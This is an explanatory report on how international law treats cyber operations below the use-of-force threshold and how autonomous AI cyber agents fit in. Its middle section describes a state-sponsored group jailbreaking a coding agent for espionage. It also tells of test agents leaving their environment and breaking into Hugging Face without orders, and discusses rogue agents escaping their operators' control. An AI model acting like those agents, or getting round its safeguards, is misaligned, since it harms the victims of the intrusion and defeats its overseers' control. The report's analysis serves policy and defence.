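# Autonomous cyber agents and international law below the use-of-force threshold

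## The legal rules and how states say they apply to cyber operations

International law is the set of rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. Some are in treaties, most importantly the Charter of the United Nations, signed in 1945, before computer networks existed. Others are customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they think the law requires it. States now broadly agree that both kinds of law cover cyber operations, such as breaking into a foreign network to copy data, shut down a service or damage equipment. They agree much less about what the law prohibits. Most hostile cyber operations fall below the threshold of the Charter's ban on the use of force, which is the clearest limit. Software known as autonomous cyber agents can now carry out significant parts of such operations without real-time human direction.

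### The legal ladder

Lawyers rank hostile acts between states on a rough scale of severity. A 2026 position paper by the Government of Slovenia covers the whole scale and provides the server and air-traffic examples below. The election example comes from Australia's contribution to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), and the aircraft and rebel examples come from the case *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986).

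| Rung | What puts an act there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | It hurts or annoys another state but breaks no rule | Limiting another state's access to servers on one's own territory |
| Breach of sovereignty | It infringes another state's authority over its territory or its government's functions | Flying military aircraft through another state's airspace without permission |
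| Prohibited intervention | It interferes by coercion in a matter that the other state is entitled to decide freely | Manipulating another state's electoral system to change the result |
| Use of force | Its scale and effects match those of a conventional use of force | Arming and training rebels who are fighting another state's government |
| Armed attack | For most states, it is force in its gravest form | Disrupting air-traffic control so that an aircraft crashes |

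The middle rungs of the ladder are based on different criteria, so they don't form a single scale of severity. Sovereignty concerns territory and government functions, intervention concerns coercion, and force concerns consequences. Altering a few thousand votes can be a prohibited intervention even though it damages nothing and injures nobody. Malicious code that ruins a private company's computers may cost far more without putting any pressure on the government. A single operation can also break several of the rules.

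A state is legally responsible when it commits an internationally wrongful act, meaning conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches an obligation it has under rules like these. This definition comes from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001, and both Slovenia and Australia apply it to cyber operations. If a criminal gang with no government ties shuts down a foreign hospital, the shutdown is a serious crime but not a wrongful act by any state, because it isn't attributable to one. A government agency's conduct is attributable to its state, but the agency breaches no obligation by reading a foreign ministry's public website.

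The rung matters because it decides what the victim may lawfully do in return. Against any act, even a lawful one, a state may use retorsion, meaning unfriendly measures that are themselves lawful, such as expelling diplomats. Only a wrongful act opens the way to countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful and which a state takes to make the wrongdoer comply. It might suspend a treaty obligation, for instance, or disrupt the server behind the operation. Countermeasures may not involve force. Force in self-defence becomes available only after an armed attack, or, on the view of Australia and some other states, when one is imminent. (There is also a narrow plea of necessity for a state facing grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. It does not depend on anyone having done wrong first.)

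A government that misjudges the legal category of a cyber operation can therefore break the law itself. If it disables a foreign server in response to an act that was merely unfriendly, no prior wrongful act justifies its response. Most states also hold that an unlawful use of force that falls short of an armed attack does not entitle the victim to use force in return. The United States disagrees. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 legal analysis, cites an April 2024 lecture in which Richard Visek, then acting legal adviser at the State Department, acknowledged that many states distinguish force from armed attack and that the United States does not.

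### Nicaragua v. United States

Several of these tests go back to a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In the early 1980s the United States financed, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. People working for the CIA also mined Nicaraguan harbours and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, and US aircraft flew over the country without permission. Nicaragua sued in 1984. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly arming rebels, but took no further part in the case after losing on jurisdiction. The court rejected this defence because an armed attack must reach a certain scale and effects, and supplying weapons to rebels does not qualify. It held that the United States had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty through the overflights and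 mines, intervened unlawfully by supporting the contras, and used force both directly and by arming and training them. Funding the contras was, by itself, intervention but not force. The court did not attribute the contras' own abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not establish that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred.

The judges used the phrase "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks from lesser incidents. States have since extended it to the lower threshold, between uses of force and acts that fall short of them. Slovenia, for example, cites the same paragraph of the judgment for this lower threshold.

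### Two meanings of "grey zone"

Writers often place hostile state activity below the use of force in a "grey zone", a phrase they use in two different senses.

Some cyber operations below the use-of-force threshold are plainly unlawful. Hardly any government would publicly defend an intelligence service that changed the vote count in a neighbouring country, for example. Such a case is grey only in practice, because the neighbour cannot lawfully respond with force and may struggle to prove who was responsible.

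In other cases states dispute whether the conduct is unlawful at all. Suppose the same service enters a foreign ministry's network and leaves dormant code there, damaging nothing. Most NATO members with published views treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can breach, while the United Kingdom treats it as a principle that cannot be breached on its own. Two allied governments could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the intrusion broke the law. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) describes a grey zone of this kind in the law, which only states can authoritatively clarify. Denmark's 2023 position, reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law*, goes further and accepts that some cyber acts may be hostile and yet not regulated by international law at all.

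Clearer rules would narrow the legal disputes, but they would do little about the altered vote count, where the rule is already clear and states lack either proof or the will to respond.

### How states came to state the law

The UN took up the subject in 2004 with a small group of governmental experts, which finished without a report. A second group's report, in 2010, mainly recommended more dialogue and confidence-building measures, as Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) recounts. In 2013 a third group took the important step of agreeing that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. The 2015 group repeated this and added eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, which supplement the law without changing it. The 2016–17 group could not agree on a report, but the last group did in May 2021. With that group's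 work, the UN published a compendium in which 15 governments, including Australia, Kenya, Russia and the United States but not China, explained how they interpret the law.

Scholars were working on the same questions outside the UN. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia, sponsored the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts set out rules for cyber operations with commentary. The first edition appeared in 2013 and dealt mainly with force and armed conflict. Version 2.0, from 2017, added the peacetime rules that matter for most hostile operations. The manuals are not law, although governments cite them very often. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page describes version 2.0 as the views of its authors alone, not those of NATO or any state. In 2021 the CCDCOE invited experts to comment for a version 3.0 that would cover newer state practice.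 That version does not appear to have been published as of December 2026, and Slovenia's 2026 paper still relies on version 2.0.

States also began to state their views jointly. The African Union issued a common position in January 2024, and the EU's member states adopted a declaration on their common understanding of the law that November. The UN had by then moved the discussion from small expert groups to working groups open to every member. The second working group ended in July 2025. In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Jeff Biller of the US Air Force Academy faults it for making little effort to clarify doctrine. He writes that it reaffirmed that international law applies and treated further discussion as an exchange of views.

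The working group did agree on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which runs in five-year cycles and decides by consensus (Global Partners Digital, 2026). It elected El Salvador to the chair for two years at an organisational session in March 2026 and held its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July. At the plenary, Switzerland spoke for 33 states that want structured discussion of five areas of law, starting with sovereignty and intervention. New Zealand's delegate said that states agree coercive cyber operations are unlawful, but that the threshold at which an operation becomes coercive is "less settled". Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

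Legal progress so far is slight. The plenary adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, but delegations argued over who should appoint the people running two new thematic groups and which outside organisations could take part. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied for accreditation. The thematic groups, which should allow more technical discussion than the plenary, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. EU Cyber Direct also notes that the Mechanism is flexible enough to address AI, which the old working group had no mandate to do. This change bears directly on autonomous agents. The Mechanism's chair also co-chairs the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

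### What a national position is worth

A national position is a state's published statement of how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations. The number of states with one depends on whether collective positions count. The EU told the July plenary that over 100 states had published positions "individually or collectively". *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same figure. The African Union has 55 members and the EU has 27, so their two collective texts account for most of that total. The Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database of such documents, holds the individual views of 35 states, according to the University of Exeter's *Influential international Cyber Law Toolkit nominated for prestigious award*. Within NATO, 17 of 32 members had their own position in early 2026, and 10 more had only the EU declaration.

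These national positions matter because they are fairly direct evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits a practice. A customary rule requires both that belief and a general practice among states. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that the legal significance of states' positions is unsettled, but that at a minimum they count as *opinio juris*. Liivoja is discussing the law of armed conflict, but the reasoning seems to apply to the peacetime rules too. At a December 2024 session recorded in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024), Poland made the broader claim that publishing positions gives states a chance to develop customary law.

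State practice is harder to establish than stated positions, because states conduct most cyber operations in secret and rarely explain them. Outsiders often cannot tell what a state did, let alone whether it thought it had a right to do it. A government's published statement is valuable because it may be the only public evidence of how that government interprets the law. Much of the argument about customary law in this field therefore rests on what states say, with little visible conduct to check it against.

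National positions also need some discounting, because they differ greatly in detail and a state that stays silent on a point has not agreed to anything. Liis Vihul, the managing editor of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, describes them in an article from Estonia's e-Governance Academy as political tools as well as legal documents, which some states use to show adversaries where their red lines are. Israel told the July plenary that, because views are so far apart, states should be careful before asserting that a given position is existing law. That caution seems right for the disputed thresholds, but much less so where nearly everyone who has spoken agrees, as on election tampering.

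Many states have not stated a position because they lack the staff to draft one. Kiribati sent three people to the July plenary, including the officer who would draft its national position alongside other duties. It would be a mistake to read these states' silence as consent to the views of better-staffed governments.

### A new treaty or the existing law

A treaty could in principle settle the thresholds directly, and Russia wants one. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July plenary. NAIIS, a Russian non-governmental organisation, supports a UN convention on information security and argues that binding rules could help protect supply chains and stop malicious software from spreading. China, Cuba and some others have also favoured new binding rules. Biller notes that Russia and China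 both accept in general terms that existing law applies, but avoid saying how.

European governments, South Korea, Israel and others answer that existing law is enough and that states should concentrate on applying it. Czechia objects that technology moves so fast that a treaty might be obsolete before everyone had ratified it. Several smaller states take a position between the two camps. Kiribati spent three years in the negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention, and its delegate said its networks were "not one day better defended" at the end. It does not oppose new obligations but wants help understanding the present ones first. Cameroon and Malawi would consider a treaty if careful study found real gaps in existing law.

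States have agreed since 2013 that the law applies but still have not settled where its main thresholds lie, and supporters of a treaty can fairly point this out. It is hard to see how a treaty conference would solve the problem, because governments that cannot agree on whether sovereignty is a rule would also disagree about it when drafting a treaty. Some may prefer vague rules. Biller suspects this is true of the law of armed conflict, where clearer rules would restrict operations that states find useful. The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so either camp can block the other there. For now, the thresholds will move mainly through what states publish and do, including what they let their software do.

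## What autonomous cyber agents are and what they have done

Programs have attacked computers without human direction since the 1980s, so today's agents are not the first to work without a human operator. In a 2019 paper for the CCDCOE, Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga define autonomy as a system's ability to perform a task without real-time interaction with a human. Even a program that performs a very simple task can meet this definition. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, collects essays on the legal questions that such systems raise.

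### Degrees of autonomy

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, easily meets the definition. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, had to work on a control network with no internet connection. Its developers could not count on steering it there, so they specified in the code which equipment to look for and what to do to it. An automated firewall is autonomous in the same sense. It compares incoming traffic with a set of rules and blocks whatever matches, thousands of times a second, without anyone approving each decision.

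A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. A person gives it a goal, such as getting into a certain network, and the agent works out how to reach it as it goes. Its operator can't list everything it will do in advance, as Stuxnet's developers in principle could, because the steps depend on what the agent finds and how the model interprets it.

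For this reason some writers call a system "automated" if it follows steps fixed in advance and "autonomous" only if it can adapt to the unexpected. By that definition, the firewall and most worms are automated. Both distinctions matter for the law. The first concerns whether a person was involved at the moment of the act, and the second concerns how well anyone could have foreseen it. Even a simple program's behavior can be only partly foreseeable. The Morris worm of 1988 spread much faster than the student who wrote it had intended and clogged a good part of the early internet.

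The word "agentic" is narrower than "autonomous". Richoux and Corbett, who write about how hard agentic systems are to control, note that people have recently used the word for systems that are driven by language models and can act without direct human oversight. They say that autonomy in cyberspace is a broader subject, but that these systems now predominate in it.

Writers also describe autonomy by a person's place in the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the software proposes a step and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts without waiting, while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene. One operation can combine all three. A hacker might choose the target, watch while an agent maps the network, and then leave it unattended to try passwords.

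Being on the loop can give a person very little control in practice. Someone watching a single agent work through a network for five hours has time to object, but not if they are watching several hundred agents at once.

### Offensive and defensive agents

An offensive agent enters or disrupts systems that belong to someone else. Passive defence stays inside the defender's own network, where it might block traffic, isolate an infected laptop or install a patch. Active defence operates outside that network, for example by disabling the server that an attack is coming from. Some security companies also use "active defence" for aggressive measures on their own networks, such as decoy servers. The network boundary is the more useful distinction for international law because an act beyond it may take effect in another state.

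A measure can also cross that boundary by itself. If a defender hides a tracking program in a document and lets a thief take it, the program may soon be running on a computer abroad, even though the defender acted only inside its own network.

Offensive and defensive agents often run on the same software. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that several of the hacking frameworks criminals now use began as tools for red teaming, in which an organisation has friendly hackers attack its systems to find weak points. Inspecting the code would not show whether a given copy is defensive, because that depends on where someone runs it and with whose permission.

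Autonomy and skill are separate properties, and most worms are highly autonomous but not very skilled. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, combines the two in the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" (HACCAs). *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026) uses it for AI systems that can run multi-stage campaigns on their own at the level of top criminal or state-affiliated groups. The report also considers rogue HACCAs that escape their operators' control for long periods. Researchers from the institute argue in Just Security, a US law and policy site, that states have powerful incentives to work towards such agents. None of the real attacks described below clearly reaches the HACCA level, although the latest laboratory tests come close.

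### The Claude Code campaign

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it assessed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets around the world. The group had built its own software around the agent and jailbroken it, bypassing the training that normally makes the model refuse such work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the operation. Just Security calls it the first known large-scale campaign planned and carried out mainly by an AI system.

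The percentage measures the share of the work, not of the important decisions. By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and stepped in at a handful of points in each intrusion, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. Lawyers would ask about these decisions first. The group's purpose was espionage, and it succeeded in only a small number of cases. The model sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

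Anthropic knew all this because the attackers used its service, where it could watch their accounts. This gave it an unusually good view of what the agent did, but less direct evidence of who was instructing it. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained too little technical detail for outsiders to check, and the attribution to China relies on the company's own account.

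### exploit_agent and the attack on the European Commission

A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, described an operation with no human in the loop, run by a system that its analysts named "exploit_agent". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system links several AI agents, which use both leading commercial models and models hosted by the attackers. It watches widely used software for security updates, infers which flaw each one fixes, then writes an attack on that flaw and launches it against systems that haven't installed the update.

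The analysts found the operation's code and a server where it stored data from victims. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Other scripts explored networks from within, guessed passwords and installed hidden access points, and one deleted rival hackers' access points. Otto's account does not quantify the damage.

Google did not name a group or state. It described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including a note in a configuration file on where to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation". Such comments do not show who the attackers worked for, and anyone who wanted to mislead investigators could have written them.

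Google wrote that attackers had for the first time managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Otto's paraphrase, that AI ran the attack from end to end, is broader than Google's claim, because discovery and exploitation are only the middle of an operation. A person still built the system and supplied the keys, and a person presumably had a use for the stolen data.

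The attack with the clearest practical consequences so far hit the European Commission in October 2026. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, and this passive defence may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators had found no broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

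A European Commission spokesperson spoke of an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. POLITICO reported that the EU's computer emergency team had identified it as ARTEX, a free and publicly available hacking platform. The FBI had warned the week before that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), the attack was the first with an AI tool that the EU had reported, and the official who confirmed it did not say who was responsible. It is also not publicly known how much of the attack the tool carried out by itself.

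### What agents can do in tests

Evidence from real attacks is patchy because it depends on what victims and AI companies notice and choose to publish. Controlled tests give better measurements, but under more artificial conditions. The most informative public tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models before and after release.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI first gave it "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

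Each of those challenges tests a single skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. The Last Ones imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next-best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Cooling Tower adds industrial control equipment. Zero Energy, the newest range, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The table shows how often models completed each range in full.

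| AISI's report | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
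| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 attempts |

The April ranges were easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. That uncertainty is not evidence that the model would have failed. The model's failure on Cooling Tower also showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version got through a month later.

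AI models' cyber capabilities have repeatedly improved faster than testers expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

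AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so the models had to find their own. Both Astra models did so without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%.

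Several features of the test made the models' job easier. AISI tested them with the safety measures that normally limit hacking help switched off (also noted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI offers the more permissive version of the model only to approved security users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The range had automated controls but no security team to respond. It was also smaller than most company networks, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

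Even so, the test comes close to the HACCA definition. According to Thesis9, AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also cause incidents during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Nobody had ordered them to, and Otto describes the intrusion as apparently not aimed at specific targets. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer, but responsibility under international law is a separate question.

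In the Claude Code campaign, people chose the victims and let an agent do most of the work. The people behind exploit_agent chose at least the kind of attack. At OpenAI, people decided to run a test, but nobody decided to attack a real company. Terms like "human in the loop" don't capture this difference well. Someone who found the traces at Hugging Face could easily have taken them for a deliberate attack by a competent group.

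Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. An agent can therefore end up in a stranger's network without extraordinary skill if it has a goal, a connection and a victim with ordinary weaknesses.

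### Speed, scale and stealth

Speed is the agents' best-documented advantage. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. In a criminal case that Google investigated, attackers took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to run a framework of several AI agents. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that the criminals carried out a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. A victim would struggle to assemble the right people in that time, let alone work out which state, if any, was behind the attack.

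After the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

The median computing cost of taking over Zero Energy was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If real networks were similar, which is a big assumption, a thousand intrusions would cost about $168,000, less than the yearly cost of employing two or three skilled hackers in a rich country. Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them) in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI finding more flaws, although the count alone doesn't show who or what found them.

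The agents seen so far are bad at hiding. Google found that they favor speed over stealth and leave obvious traces, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the same of ARTEX and similar frameworks. But investigators see only the attacks that someone detects, so their sample would leave out any agent that stayed hidden. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. AISI's tests don't show whether agents can avoid detection, because nobody was watching the networks for intruders.

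Noise also helps defenders less with attribution than with detection. The Commission noticed that it was under attack, and its investigators reportedly identified the tool as ARTEX. But anyone can download ARTEX, so a spy agency and a teenager can leave the same traces, which are then of little use in identifying the attacker.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

The NCSC thinks ordinary security measures can deal with most of this. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Martin quotes its assessment that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by following best practice, such as installing updates promptly and controlling who can log in to what. On this view, there is now less room for error, because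 a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes. Richard Horne, who heads the agency, likewise says the threat is growing because attackers can find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale.

The summer's test incidents support this view, since most of the models got in through exposed credentials and other basic weaknesses. The Zero Energy result is harder to fit with it, because that network followed many standard defensive practices, the NCSC itself had advised on the design, and two models still got through every time they finished a run. Automated attacks on newly fixed flaws also make the advice to install updates harder to follow, because organisations have less time.

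The two findings are compatible if they concern different attackers. The NCSC describes what criminals do today, largely with free frameworks and either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AISI tested some of the strongest models with their safeguards off. Ordinary measures probably stop most of those criminals, but will stop fewer attacks as cheap models improve. Using AI for defence is not yet a full answer. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in Martin's report that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks are likely to outpace automated defences. The ordinary measure missing from Zero Energy was a human security team that notices intruders and responds.

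## When a cyber operation counts as a use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The article does not refer to specific weapons, and the International Court of Justice held in a 1996 opinion on nuclear arms that it covers any use of force, whatever the weapon. A state may lawfully use force abroad only with the territorial state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence.

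Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "force" means. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, which collects national positions up to 2023, says that the UN Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban on force beyond armed force. Lawyers have therefore generally treated embargoes and other economic pressure as outside the ban. A cyber operation does not look much like armed force either, but it can cause physical harm, for example by making two trains collide.

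States deal with this by looking at consequences. On this approach it makes no difference whether a person typed the commands or an agent chose them. If destroying a power station with a missile is force, so is destroying it through its control system. (Scholars do disagree about whether a state must have intended the damage.)

### Scale and effects

The *Tallinn Manual* takes the "scale and effects" test that the *Nicaragua* judgment used for armed attacks and applies it to uses of force. Under Rule 69 of version 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) explains that the same method should work for both because every armed attack is also a use of force. Michael Schmitt was the general editor of both versions of the manual, so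 he has a stake in his report that states are following them.

The reasoning has a gap because the court was sorting acts that were already forcible into more and less serious ones, so its test does not show what makes an act forcible. Rule 69 fills this gap with a comparison between cyber operations and conventional ones. The comparison is easy when an operation causes an explosion and much harder when the effect has no conventional counterpart. Still, the test has been accepted, and its authority now comes mainly from that acceptance. No state has objected to it, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have adopted much the same reasoning, and NATO put the test into its cyber doctrine in 2020.

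The court had also found that the United States used force by arming and training rebels, even though handing over weapons did no damage in itself. The Tallinn Manual concludes that a cyber operation can be a use of force without directly injuring anyone or destroying anything, and it lists eight factors to help judge the harder cases.

| Factor | What makes an operation look more like force |
|---|---|
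| Severity | It kills, injures or destroys, or its other effects are wide and long-lasting |
| Immediacy | The harm comes quickly and leaves little time for a peaceful settlement |
| Directness | Few other causes come between the operation and the harm |
| Invasiveness | It penetrates secure or sensitive systems in the target state |
| Measurability | The victim can identify and quantify the consequences |
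| Military character | It is connected with armed forces or a military operation |
| State involvement | A state runs it or is closely involved in it |
| Presumptive legality | It is unlike propaganda, espionage and other acts that international law does not generally prohibit |

Severity is the only factor that can determine by itself whether an operation counts as a use of force. An operation that penetrates a very secure system but causes only a brief inconvenience is unlikely to qualify. Measurability is hard to apply in practice because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, the damage from a cyber operation is often difficult to quantify.

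The experts meant the factors as a prediction of what governments would consider, and did not claim the list was complete. Denmark repeated all eight in 2023 but acknowledged that few states had endorsed them. The Netherlands finds them useful but says they "are not binding legal criteria". Other governments use some of the factors and add their own, such as the attacker's intent (the United States) or the origin of the operation (France). Two competent lawyers could apply the same factors to an operation and disagree about whether it was a use of force.

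Agents could complicate several of the factors. Their speed makes harm more immediate. A state's involvement is harder to see if it uses a free tool such as ARTEX, the hacking platform reportedly used against the European Commission. The state might also argue that the harm was indirect because the agent made so many choices along the way, though that argument seems weak if the state sent the agent to cause that harm.

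### Physical damage and injury

Governments that often disagree, including those of the United States, Israel and Iran, accept that serious physical harm can make a cyber operation a use of force. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave the examples of triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. In 2020 Israel gave the example of reprogramming railway controls so that trains collide. The same year, Iran's armed forces referred to widespread and grave "material damage to property and/or persons".

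Some states also count harm that has not happened yet. Israel asks whether an operation "is expected to cause" physical harm, and Australia considers the consequences that the operator intended or could reasonably have expected. These tests are harder to apply to an agent that works out its own route through a network, because the operator may not know which machines it will touch.

Poland's 2022 list of possible uses of force begins with permanent and significant damage to a power plant. It also includes deactivating a missile defence system, which might not cause physical damage.

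### Loss of functionality or data

Ireland has one of the clearest positions on operations that stop a system working without damaging it. In July 2023 it said that force may include "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure". In 2021 Norway said that ransomware or other digital sabotage could be force if it severely disrupted the functioning of the state, for example by hitting the power grid. Singapore went further the same year and said that a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure could be an armed attack. This implies that such an outage can also be a use of force, since every armed attack is one.

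Several other texts are vaguer than commentators suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) cites the EU, New Zealand and Costa Rica for the view that non-physical harm can amount to a use of force. He argues that impairing networks, or changing or deleting data, can qualify.

The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) notes that a cyber operation can disrupt the systems modern societies rely on "without resulting in any physical damage". It considers an operation a use of force whenever its scale and effects are comparable to those of a traditional use of force. The declaration does not say that loss of functionality may be enough, but readers can easily infer it.

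New Zealand's 2020 position refers to effects on "state functioning". Just Security's *New Zealand Pushes the Dialogue on International Cyber Law Forward* presumes that this phrase covers a sufficiently severe loss of functionality, and notes that it could refer to either the work of government or key sectors such as transport. New Zealand updated its position in June 2025, but the changes focused on other subjects, according to *New Zealand's updated position statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025).

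Costa Rica is harder to classify. In 2023 it defined force as causing "damage to persons or property" in another state, and said that a cyber operation qualifies if it can do harm like that of a conventional weapon. It also uses the phrase "loss of functionality", but the passage that Lawfare quotes is about breaches of sovereignty, which have a lower threshold. Ransomware did extensive economic damage in Costa Rica in 2022, so the government may well favour a broad reading of "damage", but it would be safer not to count the country as a firm member of this group.

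In 2021, Italy called it "controversial" to treat a mere loss of functionality as a use of force, but added that this could be justified because states can now interrupt essential services without damaging anything. Slovenia holds that minor disruption alone is not a use of force, but that purely non-physical effects may be in some circumstances. It treats deliberate targeting of critical infrastructure as a valuable sign that an operation is a use of force.

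### Severe economic harm

Fewer states accept that economic damage could be enough, and the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway have said only that it might be. The Netherlands said in 2019 that "it cannot be ruled out" that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact is force. Denmark used similar words in 2023 about a malfunctioning financial system that leads to significant economic damage. Norway was more direct, saying in 2021 that sabotage of a state's financial and banking system "may amount to the use of force" if it causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation.

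France went furthest in 2019, when its armed forces ministry wrote that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused "substantial loss of life or considerable physical or ...". But its example is a failure of critical infrastructure that might paralyse whole areas of national activity, set off technological or ecological disasters and claim many victims, which is much more extreme than a financial loss. Finland has said only that the question of economic collapse merits further consideration.

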